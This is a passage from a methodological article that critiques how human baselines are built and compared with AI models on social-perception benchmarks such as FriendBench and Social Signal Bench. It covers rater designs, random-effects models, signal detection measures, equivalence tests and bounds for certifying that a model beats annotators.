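| After one round of peer editing | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| After four rounds | 0.48 | 0.39 |

After the first round, the two forms no longer differed significantly. The first draft from audio was short, so a new listener had plenty to add. The audio summaries kept growing, to about three times the length of the first drafts. An editor who listens to the whole call again also does some of the replaying that the first writer may have skipped.

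But the second group of annotators, who did this editing after shorter training, may have preferred longer summaries. With only 13 calls, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the forms are equally good. The score counts facts, so recognizing that a speaker was joking or annoyed wouldn't raise it. The researchers had no way to measure whether the audio summaries captured such things.

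Rules about replay can change what a test measures. In the sarcasm study, raters could read, hear or watch each remark only once. For listeners, this made the task partly a test of attention and memory. Readers may have reread a phrase without counting it as a second reading. Scott and colleagues didn't test raters without the limit, so we don't know how much it affected the scores.

In the experiment with computer-generated voices, participants were 15 percentage points more likely to use the play and pause button with silent video than with audio, and they spent seven seconds longer on the silent video. A single hearing is more realistic for studying how people understand speech in conversation, but free replay seems fairer for comparing people with a model that can use any part of a recording while it answers.

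### Why a rater should not get the same item twice

As with PACS, the problem is memory. Suppose people are right 60% of the time from transcripts and 80% from audio, and everyone judges each item in both forms. Half read first and half listen first. Those who listen first remember what they heard, so they also score 80% on the transcripts. The average transcript score rises to 70%, and sound appears to add 10 points when it really adds 20.

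Varying the order doesn't fix this, because reading first and listening first don't affect the second answer equally. Researchers could use only each person's first answer to an item, but that would discard half the data.

In the summary study, the order in which writers used the audio and the transcript affected how many key facts they included. Some writers summarized a call after hearing it, then revised their summary with the transcript. Others started with the transcript and revised after listening. The final summaries contained 28% of the key facts when writers began with audio and 38% when they began with the transcript. Those who began with the transcript changed almost nothing after hearing the call. The effect of order is useful to know when designing a way to collect summaries, but it would distort a comparison of audio and transcripts.

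The solution is to give each person different items in different forms, as PACS and Groh and colleagues did. But each additional form requires more people. With four forms and three raters per form, each item needs 12 raters, as many as the entire panel in the sarcasm study.

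## FriendBench: about 90 raters each for text, audio and video

Guan and colleagues had nine raters per form, too few to tell whether hearing a conversation helps people judge if the speakers know each other. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 280 people nearly the same question. Each item is a clip of about 20 seconds of two people talking, and the rater decides whether they already knew each other or were meeting for the first time.

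The clips come from Seamless Interaction, a large collection of conversations that Meta released. The dataset records whether the two participants had met before, so the reference answers don't depend on other raters' opinions. Girard and colleagues used only clips of an ice-breaker game in which one person asks the other an either-or question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. In free conversation, the topic can give the answer away, because friends mention things they both know about and strangers ask each other basic questions. The game was meant to make raters judge mainly from how the two people talk to each other.

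The benchmark has 96 pairs of speakers, 48 who know each other and 48 who are strangers. They were recorded at three sites, and each site has eight same-gender and eight mixed-gender pairs of each kind. Nobody appears in more than one pair, so raters can't recognize a speaker from an earlier clip.

| Form | Raters | Average rater | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 94 | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
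| Audio | 94 | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 92 | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so people learned essentially nothing about the relationship from the transcripts. The video clips include sound, and there was no silent version, so the difference between the audio and video scores measures what the picture adds to the sound, not how much people can tell from the picture alone.

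### Six overlapping blocks

Each rater worked with one form and judged 32 of the 96 pairs, except for 13 people in the audio panel who completed 29 to 31 because of a technical problem. Judging all 96 would have meant watching 32 minutes of clips, plus the time to answer, so Girard and colleagues made six blocks of 32 pairs, with every pair in two blocks. Each pair received 25 to 35 answers per form.

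Statisticians call this an *incomplete block design*, because no rater sees every pair. The overlap between blocks helps to separate the raters' skill from the difficulty of the pairs. Suppose raters average 65% on one block and 55% on another. If the blocks shared no pairs, the first might have easier pairs or better raters. If they share 16 pairs and both groups do equally well on those, the difference probably comes from the other pairs.

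### Why voting adds 11 points in video and almost nothing in text

If all pairs were equally hard, a majority vote of 31 people would raise accuracy from 60.9% to about 89% in video, and from 56.3% to about 76% in audio. The actual accuracy of these votes was 71.9% in video and 63.5% in audio, because most people misread a sizable minority of the pairs, and adding voters doesn't correct those errors.

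To see how the score depends on panel size, Girard and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller panels from each pair's raters. Majority accuracy rises with panel size in audio and video but stays near 50% for transcripts. The table below approximates those curves using only the average rater's accuracy and the assumption that pairs vary in difficulty, with the log-odds of a correct answer (explained below) following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. That value is near the middle of the range the paper reports.

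| Raters per pair | Transcript | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 61% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 11 | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 31 | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| Very many | 50% | 64% | 74% |

The figures in the row for 31 raters are close to the results of the actual votes. About half the gain comes from the first five raters, and a panel of unlimited size would score only a point or two higher than the existing panels.

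Transcript readers didn't answer at random, even though their column is flat. Some transcripts were consistently easier than others, and readers agreed with each other slightly more than they would have by chance. Their Fleiss's kappa, an agreement measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08, compared with 0.17 for both audio and video. Readers seem to have shared some cues that pointed to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. Voting strengthens the effect of both kinds of cue, and the two effects cancel out.

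### The pairs that most people misread

Girard and colleagues list the eight hardest pairs, with the estimated probability that a person judges each correctly. All eight are below 50%, whether people use the transcript, audio or video. The hardest pair are strangers, and people recognize them as strangers 30% of the time from the transcript, 32% from audio and 22% from video. At 22% per person, a majority vote of 31 people would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

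The dataset's online description, *friend bench*, suggests why this pair is so misleading. The two strangers had been told to take turns making up a story, not to answer an either-or question, and in the clip one of them says "even now we look back". Strangers inventing a shared past could easily sound like old friends, especially to raters who have been told that the speakers are playing a different game. A second pair of strangers had the same instructions. Leaving out both pairs would change each majority-vote score by less than two points, but it would remove the conversation that people misread most.

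A few other clips depart from the intended design. Girard and colleagues excluded conversations in which people acted out a relationship, but one stranger in the benchmark had instructions to become "emotional and overwhelmed by the choice". In another clip, a speaker says "we never met any of our great grandparents", which strongly suggests that the two are related. That pair is among the eight easiest, and readers of the transcript have an estimated 71% chance of judging it correctly.

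The paper doesn't specify how tied votes were scored, but this can be partly inferred from the published scores. Ties are possible whenever an even number of people judge a pair. In video, the majority vote was correct for 70.2% of familiar pairs and 74.5% of pairs of strangers. These figures match 33 and 35 correct out of 47, but there were 48 pairs of each kind, so one of each was probably tied and left out. The overall score of 71.9% is 69 out of 96, which would count one of the two ties as correct. The transcript scores show the same pattern, and the audio scores show no sign of ties.

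Either calling every tie "familiar" or giving half credit for each tie would produce these results. The choice makes little difference, because counting both ties as right or both as wrong would move the score by only one point.

### Separating raters, pairs and forms

A difference between two panels' average scores could come from the form, the raters or the pairs they judged. To separate these, Girard and colleagues fitted a *crossed random-effects model*, which estimates all three at once:

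log-odds of a correct answer = modality effect + rater effect + pair effect

The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 62% chance about 0.5, and a 38% chance about −0.5. Adding the effects on this scale never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%.

The rater and pair effects are "random" because the model treats the raters and conversations as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much each population varies and pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the average. The effects are "crossed" because each rater judges many pairs and many raters judge each pair.

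The standard deviation between pairs was 0.67 to 0.95, depending on the form, while the standard deviation between raters was only 0.10 to 0.14. Pairs therefore varied six to seven times as much as raters. Suppose that an average rater has a 62% chance of judging an average video correctly. With standard deviations of 0.8 for pairs and 0.12 for raters, the chances would be:

| | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
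|---|---|---|
| Rater's ability, average pair | 59% | 65% |
| Pair's easiness, average rater | 43% | 79% |

The raters' raw scores are much more spread out than their abilities, because each score comes from about 32 answers and luck alone gives it a standard deviation of about eight points. The best raw scores are near 75% in every form. If everyone in the video panel had the same ability, we would expect about five of the 92 to score above the majority vote's 71.9%, but only one did.

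Raters differed too little in ability for personal traits to predict much. They also filled in a questionnaire about their social intelligence, and their scores had almost no relationship to accuracy in audio or video. The correlation for transcripts was modest (0.29), but Girard and colleagues treat it with caution because readers as a group did no better than chance.

### How certain are the gains from sound and picture?

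From the model, Girard and colleagues estimate that audio raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points over transcripts, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.9. Adding the picture to the sound raised it by a further 4.5 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 6.8. (These are Bayesian intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.)

These intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about new conversations. The model gives each pair one easiness value for all three forms, so it assumes that sound helps every pair equally on the log-odds scale. But some pairs reveal more through tone of voice and others through gesture. Girard and colleagues found that the pairs' easiness correlated at 0.52 between transcripts and audio, 0.61 between audio and video, and 0.33 between transcripts and video.

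*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering random slopes when a condition varies within items, as the form does here. A random slope would let the gain from sound differ between pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that a wrongly specified random-effects structure can change which model rankings are believable.

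A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests margins of three to four points on each side, compared with about 2.4 in the paper. Even with a margin of four points, both gains would stay above zero, but the gain from adding the picture could be as small as half a point, and the evidence that sound helps is stronger.

The comparison between people and models is much less precise, although it uses the same 96 pairs. Each human panel gave about 3,000 answers, and a pair that 20 of 31 people judge correctly counts as 65% correct in the average. A majority vote counts the same pair as right, and a model gives only one answer per pair. Comparing a vote with a model therefore means comparing two lists of 96 right-or-wrong results.

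Comparing only the majority votes loses enough precision that the gain from video, which is fairly clear from thousands of individual answers, could fail to reach significance. The vote was right on 61 pairs in audio and 69 in video. If the two votes differed in correctness on 14 pairs, with video right on 11 and audio right on three, McNemar's test from the PACS analysis would give a p-value of 0.057. If they differed on more pairs, with the same net gain of eight, the p-value would be higher.

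### How people and models use the two answers

In video, the majority vote was about equally accurate for familiar pairs and strangers, but the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, was much more accurate for strangers. *Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from a tendency to prefer one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how to apply it to any task in which people distinguish two types of stimulus.

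In this theory, each clip gives the rater some amount of evidence that the speakers know each other. The evidence follows one bell curve for strangers and another, shifted toward higher values, for familiar pairs. *d'* (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The rater answers "familiar" when the evidence is above some cutoff. The *criterion*, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the two centers. It is positive when the rater prefers to answer "stranger" and negative when the rater prefers "familiar".

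The formulas are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of familiar pairs that the rater calls familiar, and F is the share of pairs of strangers that the rater wrongly calls familiar. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

A share of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite z, so Girard and colleagues add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. In video, the model labeled 20 of the 48 familiar pairs as familiar, so H is 20.5/49, or 41.8%. It also labeled 4 of the 48 pairs of strangers as familiar, so F is 4.5/49, or 9.2%. The z values are −0.21 for H and −1.33 for F, so d' is −0.21 + 1.33 = 1.12, and c is −½ × (−0.21 − 1.33) = 0.77.

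| Video with sound | Familiar pairs right | Strangers right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.7% | 91.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |

The vote and the model separate the two kinds of pair almost equally well, but the model's cutoff for answering "familiar" is much higher. If its cutoff were at the midpoint, a d' of 1.12 would give an accuracy of about 71%, close to the vote's 71.9%. Most of the model's deficit in video may therefore come from its bias toward answering "stranger".

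In audio, the same adjustment would favor the model. The best audio model, from Google's Gemini Pro series, had a d' of 1.21 and a c of 0.86, while the human vote had a d' of 0.68 and a c near zero. With centered cutoffs, the model would score about 73% and the human vote about 63%. But with only 96 pairs, the difference of 0.53 in d' has a 95% margin of about 0.8 if the two sets of errors are independent, so it isn't strong evidence that the model is better at telling the pairs apart.

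Whether a preference for "stranger" lowers accuracy also depends on how common strangers are. If the vote and the video model each kept their current accuracy on both kinds of pair, the model would score about 82% and the vote 74% on a test with 80% strangers. With 80% familiar pairs, the model would score about 52% and the vote 71%. Girard and colleagues didn't tell the people or the models how common each answer was.

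On FriendBench, GPT-audio-1.5 scored 53.1%. It called 87.5% of the familiar pairs familiar, but also about 81% of the stranger pairs. This tendency to answer "familiar" may help explain why it beat the human listeners on accuracy in the study by Guan and colleagues, where most pairs were familiar.

The GPT-audio-1.5 result also shows that not all models are biased toward answering "stranger". In audio, Mistral's Voxtral answered "familiar" for every pair, while Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio never labeled a familiar pair correctly. Both scored close to 50%. Girard and colleagues argue that such varied biases don't seem to reflect how often two people in a conversation are strangers.

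### Do the best models match the crowd?

Girard and colleagues found no significant difference between the majority vote and the best model for text, audio or video (McNemar's test, all p > 0.4). They accurately call the two "statistically indistinguishable", but the test doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the strongest models "now match the human crowd on accuracy".

A non-significant result can mean that the difference is small or that there are too few data to detect a large one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend *equivalence testing* to distinguish the two. Researchers decide how large a difference would matter, then run a separate test in each direction to see whether they can rule out a larger one. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within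 the chosen limits. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises setting those limits in advance.

In video, the vote was right on 69 pairs and the model on 64, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. If differences of up to five points are too small to matter, the test can't show equivalence, because the observed difference is already over that limit.

The full interval is much wider. Girard and colleagues don't report how many pairs only the vote or only the model got right, but there must be at least 23 for a difference of five pairs to give a p-value above 0.4. Even with 23, the 90% interval would run from about three points in the model's favor to 13 points in the vote's favor. In audio, where the model led by about three points, the interval would run from 14 points in the model's favor to eight in the vote's if their errors were independent. Showing equivalence within five points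 would probably take about 1,000 pairs, even if the true difference were zero.

The claim that only people benefit from seeing the speakers has a similar weakness. The best model score is 66.7% in both audio and video, but a different model achieved it in each. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, improved from 63.5% with audio to 66.7% with video, a gain of 3.2 points compared with 4.5 for the average rater. Two other models, Gemini Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, did worse with video. With only 96 answers per model in each format, these results can't rule out that Gemini Flash benefits from video as much as people do.

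### The best of many models

The model's score in each form is also the highest of several, which tends to make it too high. FriendBench reports 26 models, but counts a system again for each form and reasoning setting. The configuration list contains 14 different model names, in nine entries for transcripts, 12 for audio and five for video.

If nine models guessed randomly and independently on 96 pairs, the best would score about 57.5% on average. The best model on the actual transcripts, GPT-4o mini, scored only 56.2%. Girard and colleagues recognize that neither people nor models found a usable signal in the transcripts, so the model's five-point lead over people shouldn't count as a win.

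The best audio score, 66.7%, is harder to attribute to luck. A model that guesses has about a 0.16% chance of scoring at least that far from 50%. Multiplying by 12 to allow for the number of entries gives about 2%, still below the usual threshold of 5%. For the second-best audio score, 63.5%, the same correction gives about 13%. The best score is therefore good evidence that at least one model can extract some information from the audio, but that model would probably score somewhat lower on a new set of pairs.

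The best audio model was 10.4 points ahead when compared with the average rater instead of the majority vote. Girard and colleagues say the best model falls within the range of individual human scores, some of which reached 75%. But with only 32 pairs, the variation in those scores is mostly luck. The small rater effects imply that raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of only two or three points, so a model with a true accuracy of 66.7% would be better than almost any rater in the audio panel.

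The best audio model's true accuracy is uncertain. Its observed lead over the average rater is 10.4 points, just above the 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points, and choosing the best of 12 entries weakens the evidence further. The model is probably better than a typical rater, but these data don't show by how much.

People and models can also have similar accuracy but find different pairs difficult. Girard and colleagues correlated people's average accuracy on each pair with that of all models, separately for familiar pairs and strangers so that the models' preference for one answer wouldn't hide the relationship. The correlations were 0.61 for transcripts, 0.58 for audio and 0.44 for video. For the single best model in each form, they were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.47. A single model gives only one answer per pair, which is a noisy measure of difficulty, so the lower figures for transcripts and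 audio may partly reflect noise.

### Which people and conversations the baseline represents

All the raters were US nationals living in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. People elsewhere may read the same behavior differently.

The conversations are similarly limited, because the speakers wore microphones in a motion-capture studio and were playing the first game of their session. Each pair contributes one short clip, so a pair may seem hard to read only because its 20 seconds were uninformative. Several clips per pair would help to distinguish a hard pair from a hard clip.

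"Familiar" also covers everyone from spouses to classmates. The dataset description lists 11 of the 48 familiar pairs only as "familiar-generic", and all 11 were recorded at the same site. Two of them are among the eight hardest pairs. If some of these people barely knew each other, raters who called them strangers may have judged their behavior sensibly and still received no credit.

Girard and colleagues released the individual human answers and the models' predictions, so other researchers can check many of these points. They could count the ties, leave out the storytelling clips, let the gain from sound vary from pair to pair, and calculate the exact interval for each comparison with a model. A precise comparison would still require more clips, because there are only 96 pairs.

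## Social Signal Bench: raters who do not clearly beat a fixed guess

FriendBench took its reference answers from records of whether two speakers had met. *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) uses the judgments of trained raters instead, because no record can show whether a speaker sounded hesitant. When tested against those reference answers, individual raters did not clearly beat a program that gives the same answer for every clip.

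The benchmark consists of 5- to 20-second clips from online videos, sales calls and recorded video conversations. The video version covers ten signals: agreement, confidence, interest, frustration, uncertainty, hesitation, stress, confusion, skepticism and disagreement. A clip can contain several signals or none, and 47% of the video test clips have none.

At least three raters with degrees in behavioral or social science annotated each recording. They marked when each signal occurred and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was only 0.19 for interest and 0.33 for uncertainty. It corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does for larger groups.

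### A score with partial credit

Ravi and colleagues wanted a score that reflects this disagreement and penalizes confusing two similar signals less than confusing two unrelated ones. Their *evidence-weighted F1* changes the ordinary F1 score in two ways.

Each reference label has a weight between 0 and 1. If n raters marked the signal and their average confidence is a, with low, medium and high counting as 0.33, 0.66 and 1, the weight is

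1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

One rater who marks a signal with low confidence gives it a weight of 0.33, and three such raters give it 0.70. Raters who do not mark the signal do not affect its weight, so one highly confident rater gives it full weight even if two others did not mark it. For a whole clip, the weight is an average over the time the signal lasts.

Related answers also earn partial credit. An exact match earns 1, a signal from the same group earns 0.66, a signal from a neighboring group earns 0.33, and an unrelated signal earns nothing. Uncertainty, hesitation and confusion form one group, for example. The score is

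2 × credit earned / (weight of the answers given + weight of the reference labels)

The credit for each match is multiplied by the weight of the reference label. An answer that fully or partly matches a reference label adds that label's weight to the denominator, and an answer that matches nothing adds 1.

Suppose a clip's reference labels are uncertainty, with weight 0.9, and hesitation, with weight 0.6. A rater who answers "confusion and hesitation" earns 0.66 × 0.9 for confusion, as a partial match to uncertainty, and 0.6 for hesitation, a total of 1.194. The two sums in the denominator are 1.5 each, so the score is 2 × 1.194 / 3, or 79.6%.

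| Answer | Evidence-weighted F1 | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and hesitation | 100% | 100% |
| Confusion and hesitation | 79.6% | 50.0% |
| Hesitation only | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Boredom and hesitation | 38.7% | 50.0% |

Under ordinary F1, a rater who leaves out "uncertainty" scores higher than one who instead names the closely related "confusion". The new score reverses this. Ravi and colleagues set the credit values by hand, so it is unknown whether people would judge the errors in the same proportions. For a whole test, the scorer adds up the credit and weights across all clips before dividing.

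### Raters against a fixed answer

For the human test, each rater worked alone and saw or heard only the clip. The table gives the average of the individual scores, with 95% intervals.

| | Video with sound | Audio only |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 | 4 |
| Clips that all of them labeled | 313 | 391 |
| Signals to choose from | 10 | 6 |
| Average rater | 38.9 [34.9, 42.6] | 40.6 [36.8, 44.5] |
| Best fixed answer | 39.1 | 36.2 |
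| Signal-free clips correctly left blank | 47.4% | 32.2% |

A fixed answer is the same for every clip. The best one for audio was "confidence and hesitation". Partial credit helps explain why. Confidence is a neighbor of agreement and interest, while hesitation shares a group with uncertainty and is a neighbor of frustration. This answer therefore earns at least 0.33 of the credit for any of the six signals that a clip contains.

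F1 also favors a fixed guess. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a system with no information about individual examples gets the highest expected F1 for a label by always predicting it. If the label applies to a share b of the examples, this gives an F1 of about 2b / (1 + b), or 57% when b is 40%.

A rater with real skill can score lower than the fixed guess. For example, a rater might notice this signal in half of the clips that have it and wrongly report it in 20% of the others. That rater would be right on 68% of clips, compared with 40% for always reporting the signal, but would have an F1 of 55.6%, slightly below the fixed guess. A low F1 can therefore result from reporting signals too rarely or too often, as well as from failing to recognize them.

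Given the tie in the video test, a score of 38.9 is no evidence that the raters learned anything from the clips, though they may have. A better control would be to shuffle each rater's own answers among the clips. This would keep the rater's habits, such as how often they report hesitation, but break the connection with what they saw. The difference between the real and shuffled scores would measure how much the rater learned from the clips.

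The fixed answers also had an unfair advantage, because Ravi and colleagues chose and scored them on the same clips. There are 1,023 possible fixed answers with ten signals and 63 with six, not counting a blank one, so picking the best tends to inflate its score, as with the best models on FriendBench. Ravi and colleagues therefore call the fixed answer an exploratory control. Choosing it on half of the recordings and scoring it on the other half would remove the advantage.

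In audio, the raters scored 4.4 points higher than the fixed guess, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 8.1. Correcting for the choice of fixed answer would probably increase the difference, so the raters may well be better than a fixed guess, but the evidence is not enough to show it.

### Why 40.6 and 38.9 don't measure the effect of the picture

People who only listened scored slightly higher than people who saw the picture, but this may be because the listeners had fewer signals to choose from and because different people labeled different selections of clips. Ravi and colleagues removed the four signals that the audio version leaves out, and dropped every clip that had only those signals.

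The reference answers also came from raters who could see the video. If a speaker frowned without changing their tone of voice, the reference may include a signal that no listener could have heard. The listeners' score therefore partly measures how well sound predicts what viewers reported.

Researchers could measure the effect of the picture by using the crossover design from PACS with the same clips, signals and reference answers in both conditions. They would still have to decide whether listeners or viewers should supply those answers, since either choice favors one condition.

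Ravi and colleagues removed the sound or the picture for a model they had trained on the benchmark. Its score on the full video test fell from 44.0 to 22.1 with silent video and to 15.4 with a black screen. But the model had never trained on clips without sound or picture, and with a black screen it reported no signals in 92% of them. These scores mostly reflect how the model reacts to unfamiliar input, so they don't show how much information the sound alone contains.

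### Why the number of recordings matters more than the number of clips

The 313 video clips came from only 36 recordings. Clips from the same recording share a speaker, a setting and raters. If a speaker naturally pauses a lot, a rater may wrongly report hesitation in many of that speaker's clips.

This makes the standard error larger, as with the PACS items that share clips. If every group has m items and results in the same group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r). The video test has about 8.7 clips per recording, so with a correlation of 0.2 the factor would be 1.6, and the 313 clips would provide about as much information as 123 independent ones.

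Ravi and colleagues therefore resample whole recordings. Instead of the ordinary bootstrap used for PACS, they use *subsampling*, which draws a smaller sample without putting anything back:

1. Draw n^0.7 of the n recordings, rounded up, and keep all their clips. For 36 recordings, this means drawing 13.
2. Calculate the score on those clips and its difference from the score on all the clips.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
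4. Shrink the differences by √(13/36), or 0.60, because a score from 36 recordings varies less than one from 13.
5. Use the middle 95% of the shrunken differences to calculate the interval.

They prefer this method because the scorer chooses the pairing of answers and labels that gives the highest score, and the bootstrap can give misleading intervals for a maximum, even with a lot of data.

However, the published procedure probably makes the intervals too narrow. Each draw contains 13 of the 36 recordings, so it resembles the full set more than 13 new recordings would. (Drawing all 36 every time would show no variation.) For a simple average, the interval comes out about 80% as wide as it should be (√(1 − 13/36) ≈ 0.80). If roughly the same holds for evidence-weighted F1, the video interval should run from about 34 to 43.5, and the interval for the listeners' lead from about −1.3 to 9.

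The problem is worse with very few recordings. The trained model's interval is narrower for sales calls (38.3 to 43.0, based on six recordings) than for online video (39.9 to 47.8, based on 75). The sales recordings are longer, which may explain part of the difference, but drawing four of six recordings also makes the interval about 58% as wide as it should be. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites earlier findings that the group-based bootstrap and similar methods also understate uncertainty when there are few groups.

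Ravi and colleagues used a simulation to estimate roughly how many recordings are needed to score a single signal within a given margin. If the true score is 75% and each recording gives two right-or-wrong results, a margin of ±0.05 takes about 142 recordings, and ±0.03 takes about 388.

For real recordings, 142 is probably too few. The normal formula gives the same margin for 284 independent results, so the simulation appears to treat the two results from each recording as unrelated. If the two results were always the same, the margin would require about 288 recordings. Both 142 and 288 are far above the 36 and 40 recordings in the human tests, so those tests can't give precise scores for individual signals.

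### One rater can change the result

Ravi and colleagues state that their intervals depend on the raters they observed and don't describe a wider population of annotators.

The four listeners' audio scores ranged from 30.7 to 44.5 and averaged 40.6, so the middle two must both have scored between about 42.5 and 44.5. Three listeners therefore did almost equally well, and one scored at least 11 points lower.

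Without the low scorer, the average would be about 43.9, nearly eight points above the fixed answer. With everyone included, the standard deviation between listeners is about 6.6 points. The usual formula for an average of four people gives a 95% margin of roughly 10 points, but the published margin is about 4. Four people are too few to show whether the low scorer is unusual or whether a quarter of trained raters would do as badly.

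The listeners also had very different thresholds for reporting a signal. One correctly left 83.3% of the signal-free clips blank, and another only 1.3%. These differences may explain some of the variation in their scores.

### Agreement between people is not a limit for models

Reference answers that come from people also make it harder to compare people with models. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) found six papers that reported a total of 20 systems agreeing with people more than people agreed with each other. They found no source that established the common belief that this can't happen.

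Suppose two people each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors. They agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports simulations in which a model was trained on the answers of two inconsistent annotators. The model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while their F1 against each other was 0.58. The model had learned which answer was more likely in each case, without the annotators' random variation. But when the annotators relied heavily on information the model didn't have, its F1 could be lower than theirs.

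Combining several people's labels gives models another advantage, because random errors partly cancel out. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of rating scientific figures, a model was within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time, while two raters were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. These percentages measure different things. If people's ratings vary around a true value with a standard deviation of one point, two raters will be within a point of each other 52% of the time, but each will be within a point of the average of many raters 68% of the time.

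The raters on Social Signal Bench have the same disadvantage. Ravi and colleagues note that an individual can score below a model partly because the reference combines several people's judgments.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, ask whether researchers can show that a model is more accurate than people when the true answers exist but nobody knows them. They calculate an upper limit for the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit for the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

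The limit for people comes from how often they agree:

average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

Two annotators who are both right must agree. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, two annotators with accuracies p and q are both right at least p × q of the time, so they agree at least that often. Averaging their agreement over all pairs and taking the square root gives the limit. In the example with 68% agreement, the limit is √0.68, or 82.5%, slightly above the true accuracy of 80%. Mistakes that people share increase their agreement and raise the limit, making it harder for a model to pass.

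The limit for the model is its agreement with the combined human label, such as a majority vote:

model's agreement with the combined label ≤ model's true accuracy

This holds if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. A model that guesses at random meets this condition, but one that has learned people's mistakes may not. Suppose the majority is wrong on 10 of 100 yes/no items, and the model repeats 8 of those mistakes and matches the majority on 89 of the other 90 items. The model then agrees with the majority 97% of the time but is right only 91% of the time, so the supposed lower limit is six points too high.

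Xu and colleagues tested both conditions on tasks with known answers. Ten crowdworkers named the most common color in each of 100 images and the most common shape in each of another 100. The conditions held for both tasks. When the workers' vote on shapes was wrong, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time.

But those models had learned from generated images with known contents, so they couldn't have learned people's mistakes. Language models usually train on human labels, as BERT did for QQP, where it seemed to learn the labelers' habits. The experiment therefore doesn't test the condition where its result is most likely to fail.

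Xu and colleagues then applied the method to human labels for the sentiment of film reviews (SST) and for whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (SNLI).

| Task | Upper limit for the average annotator | Best model's lower limit | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five levels of sentiment | 66.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| SST, positive or negative | 93.9% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
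| SNLI | 87.9% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

The confidence score allows for sampling error in both limits. It is much higher for SNLI partly because SNLI has 10,000 test items, compared with 1,821 for the two-way sentiment task.

These scores use a version of the human limit that the proof doesn't fully cover. The proof counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%, while the version in the table leaves it out and can be too low when there are few annotators. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree 60% of the time. The table's version then gives a limit of 77.5%, although their average accuracy is 80%.

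With the proven version, the human limit for SNLI rises to 90.4%, and confidence in the best model falls to about 0.7. The tighter version is reasonable if annotators are assigned at random from a large pool, because each label then has the same expected accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe SNLI's annotators as sampled from a large, diverse pool, so the higher confidence may be justified if the model didn't learn the annotators' mistakes.

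Even then, the result applies only to the average annotator. The model that passed on two-way sentiment scored 97.1%, slightly below the 97.8% that a majority vote of five GLUE workers scored on a sample from the same task.

Applying the method to Social Signal Bench would require splitting each clip into separate yes/no questions, because the proof covers only tasks with one answer per item. A program could then pass on rare signals without detecting anything. Suppose a signal is present in 10% of clips, and three raters with no skill each report it in a random 10%. They agree with each other 82% of the time, so the tighter limit on their accuracy is 90.6%. A program that never reports the signal would pass, because it matches their majority vote 97.2% of the time. It is also more accurate than the raters, at 90% compared with 82%.

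Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers, where possible, to check the assumptions, but this may be impossible for social signals. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects to the assumption that every item has a single correct label. People may disagree because several answers are plausible. Ravi and colleagues say that their labels record what trained observers perceived, not what the speakers felt. If two observers reasonably differ about whether someone sounds skeptical, there may be no true answer to measure anyone's accuracy against.

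### Comparing a model and a person with the same people

Researchers can still test whether a model agrees with a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove one annotator at a time and score both that annotator and the model against the others.

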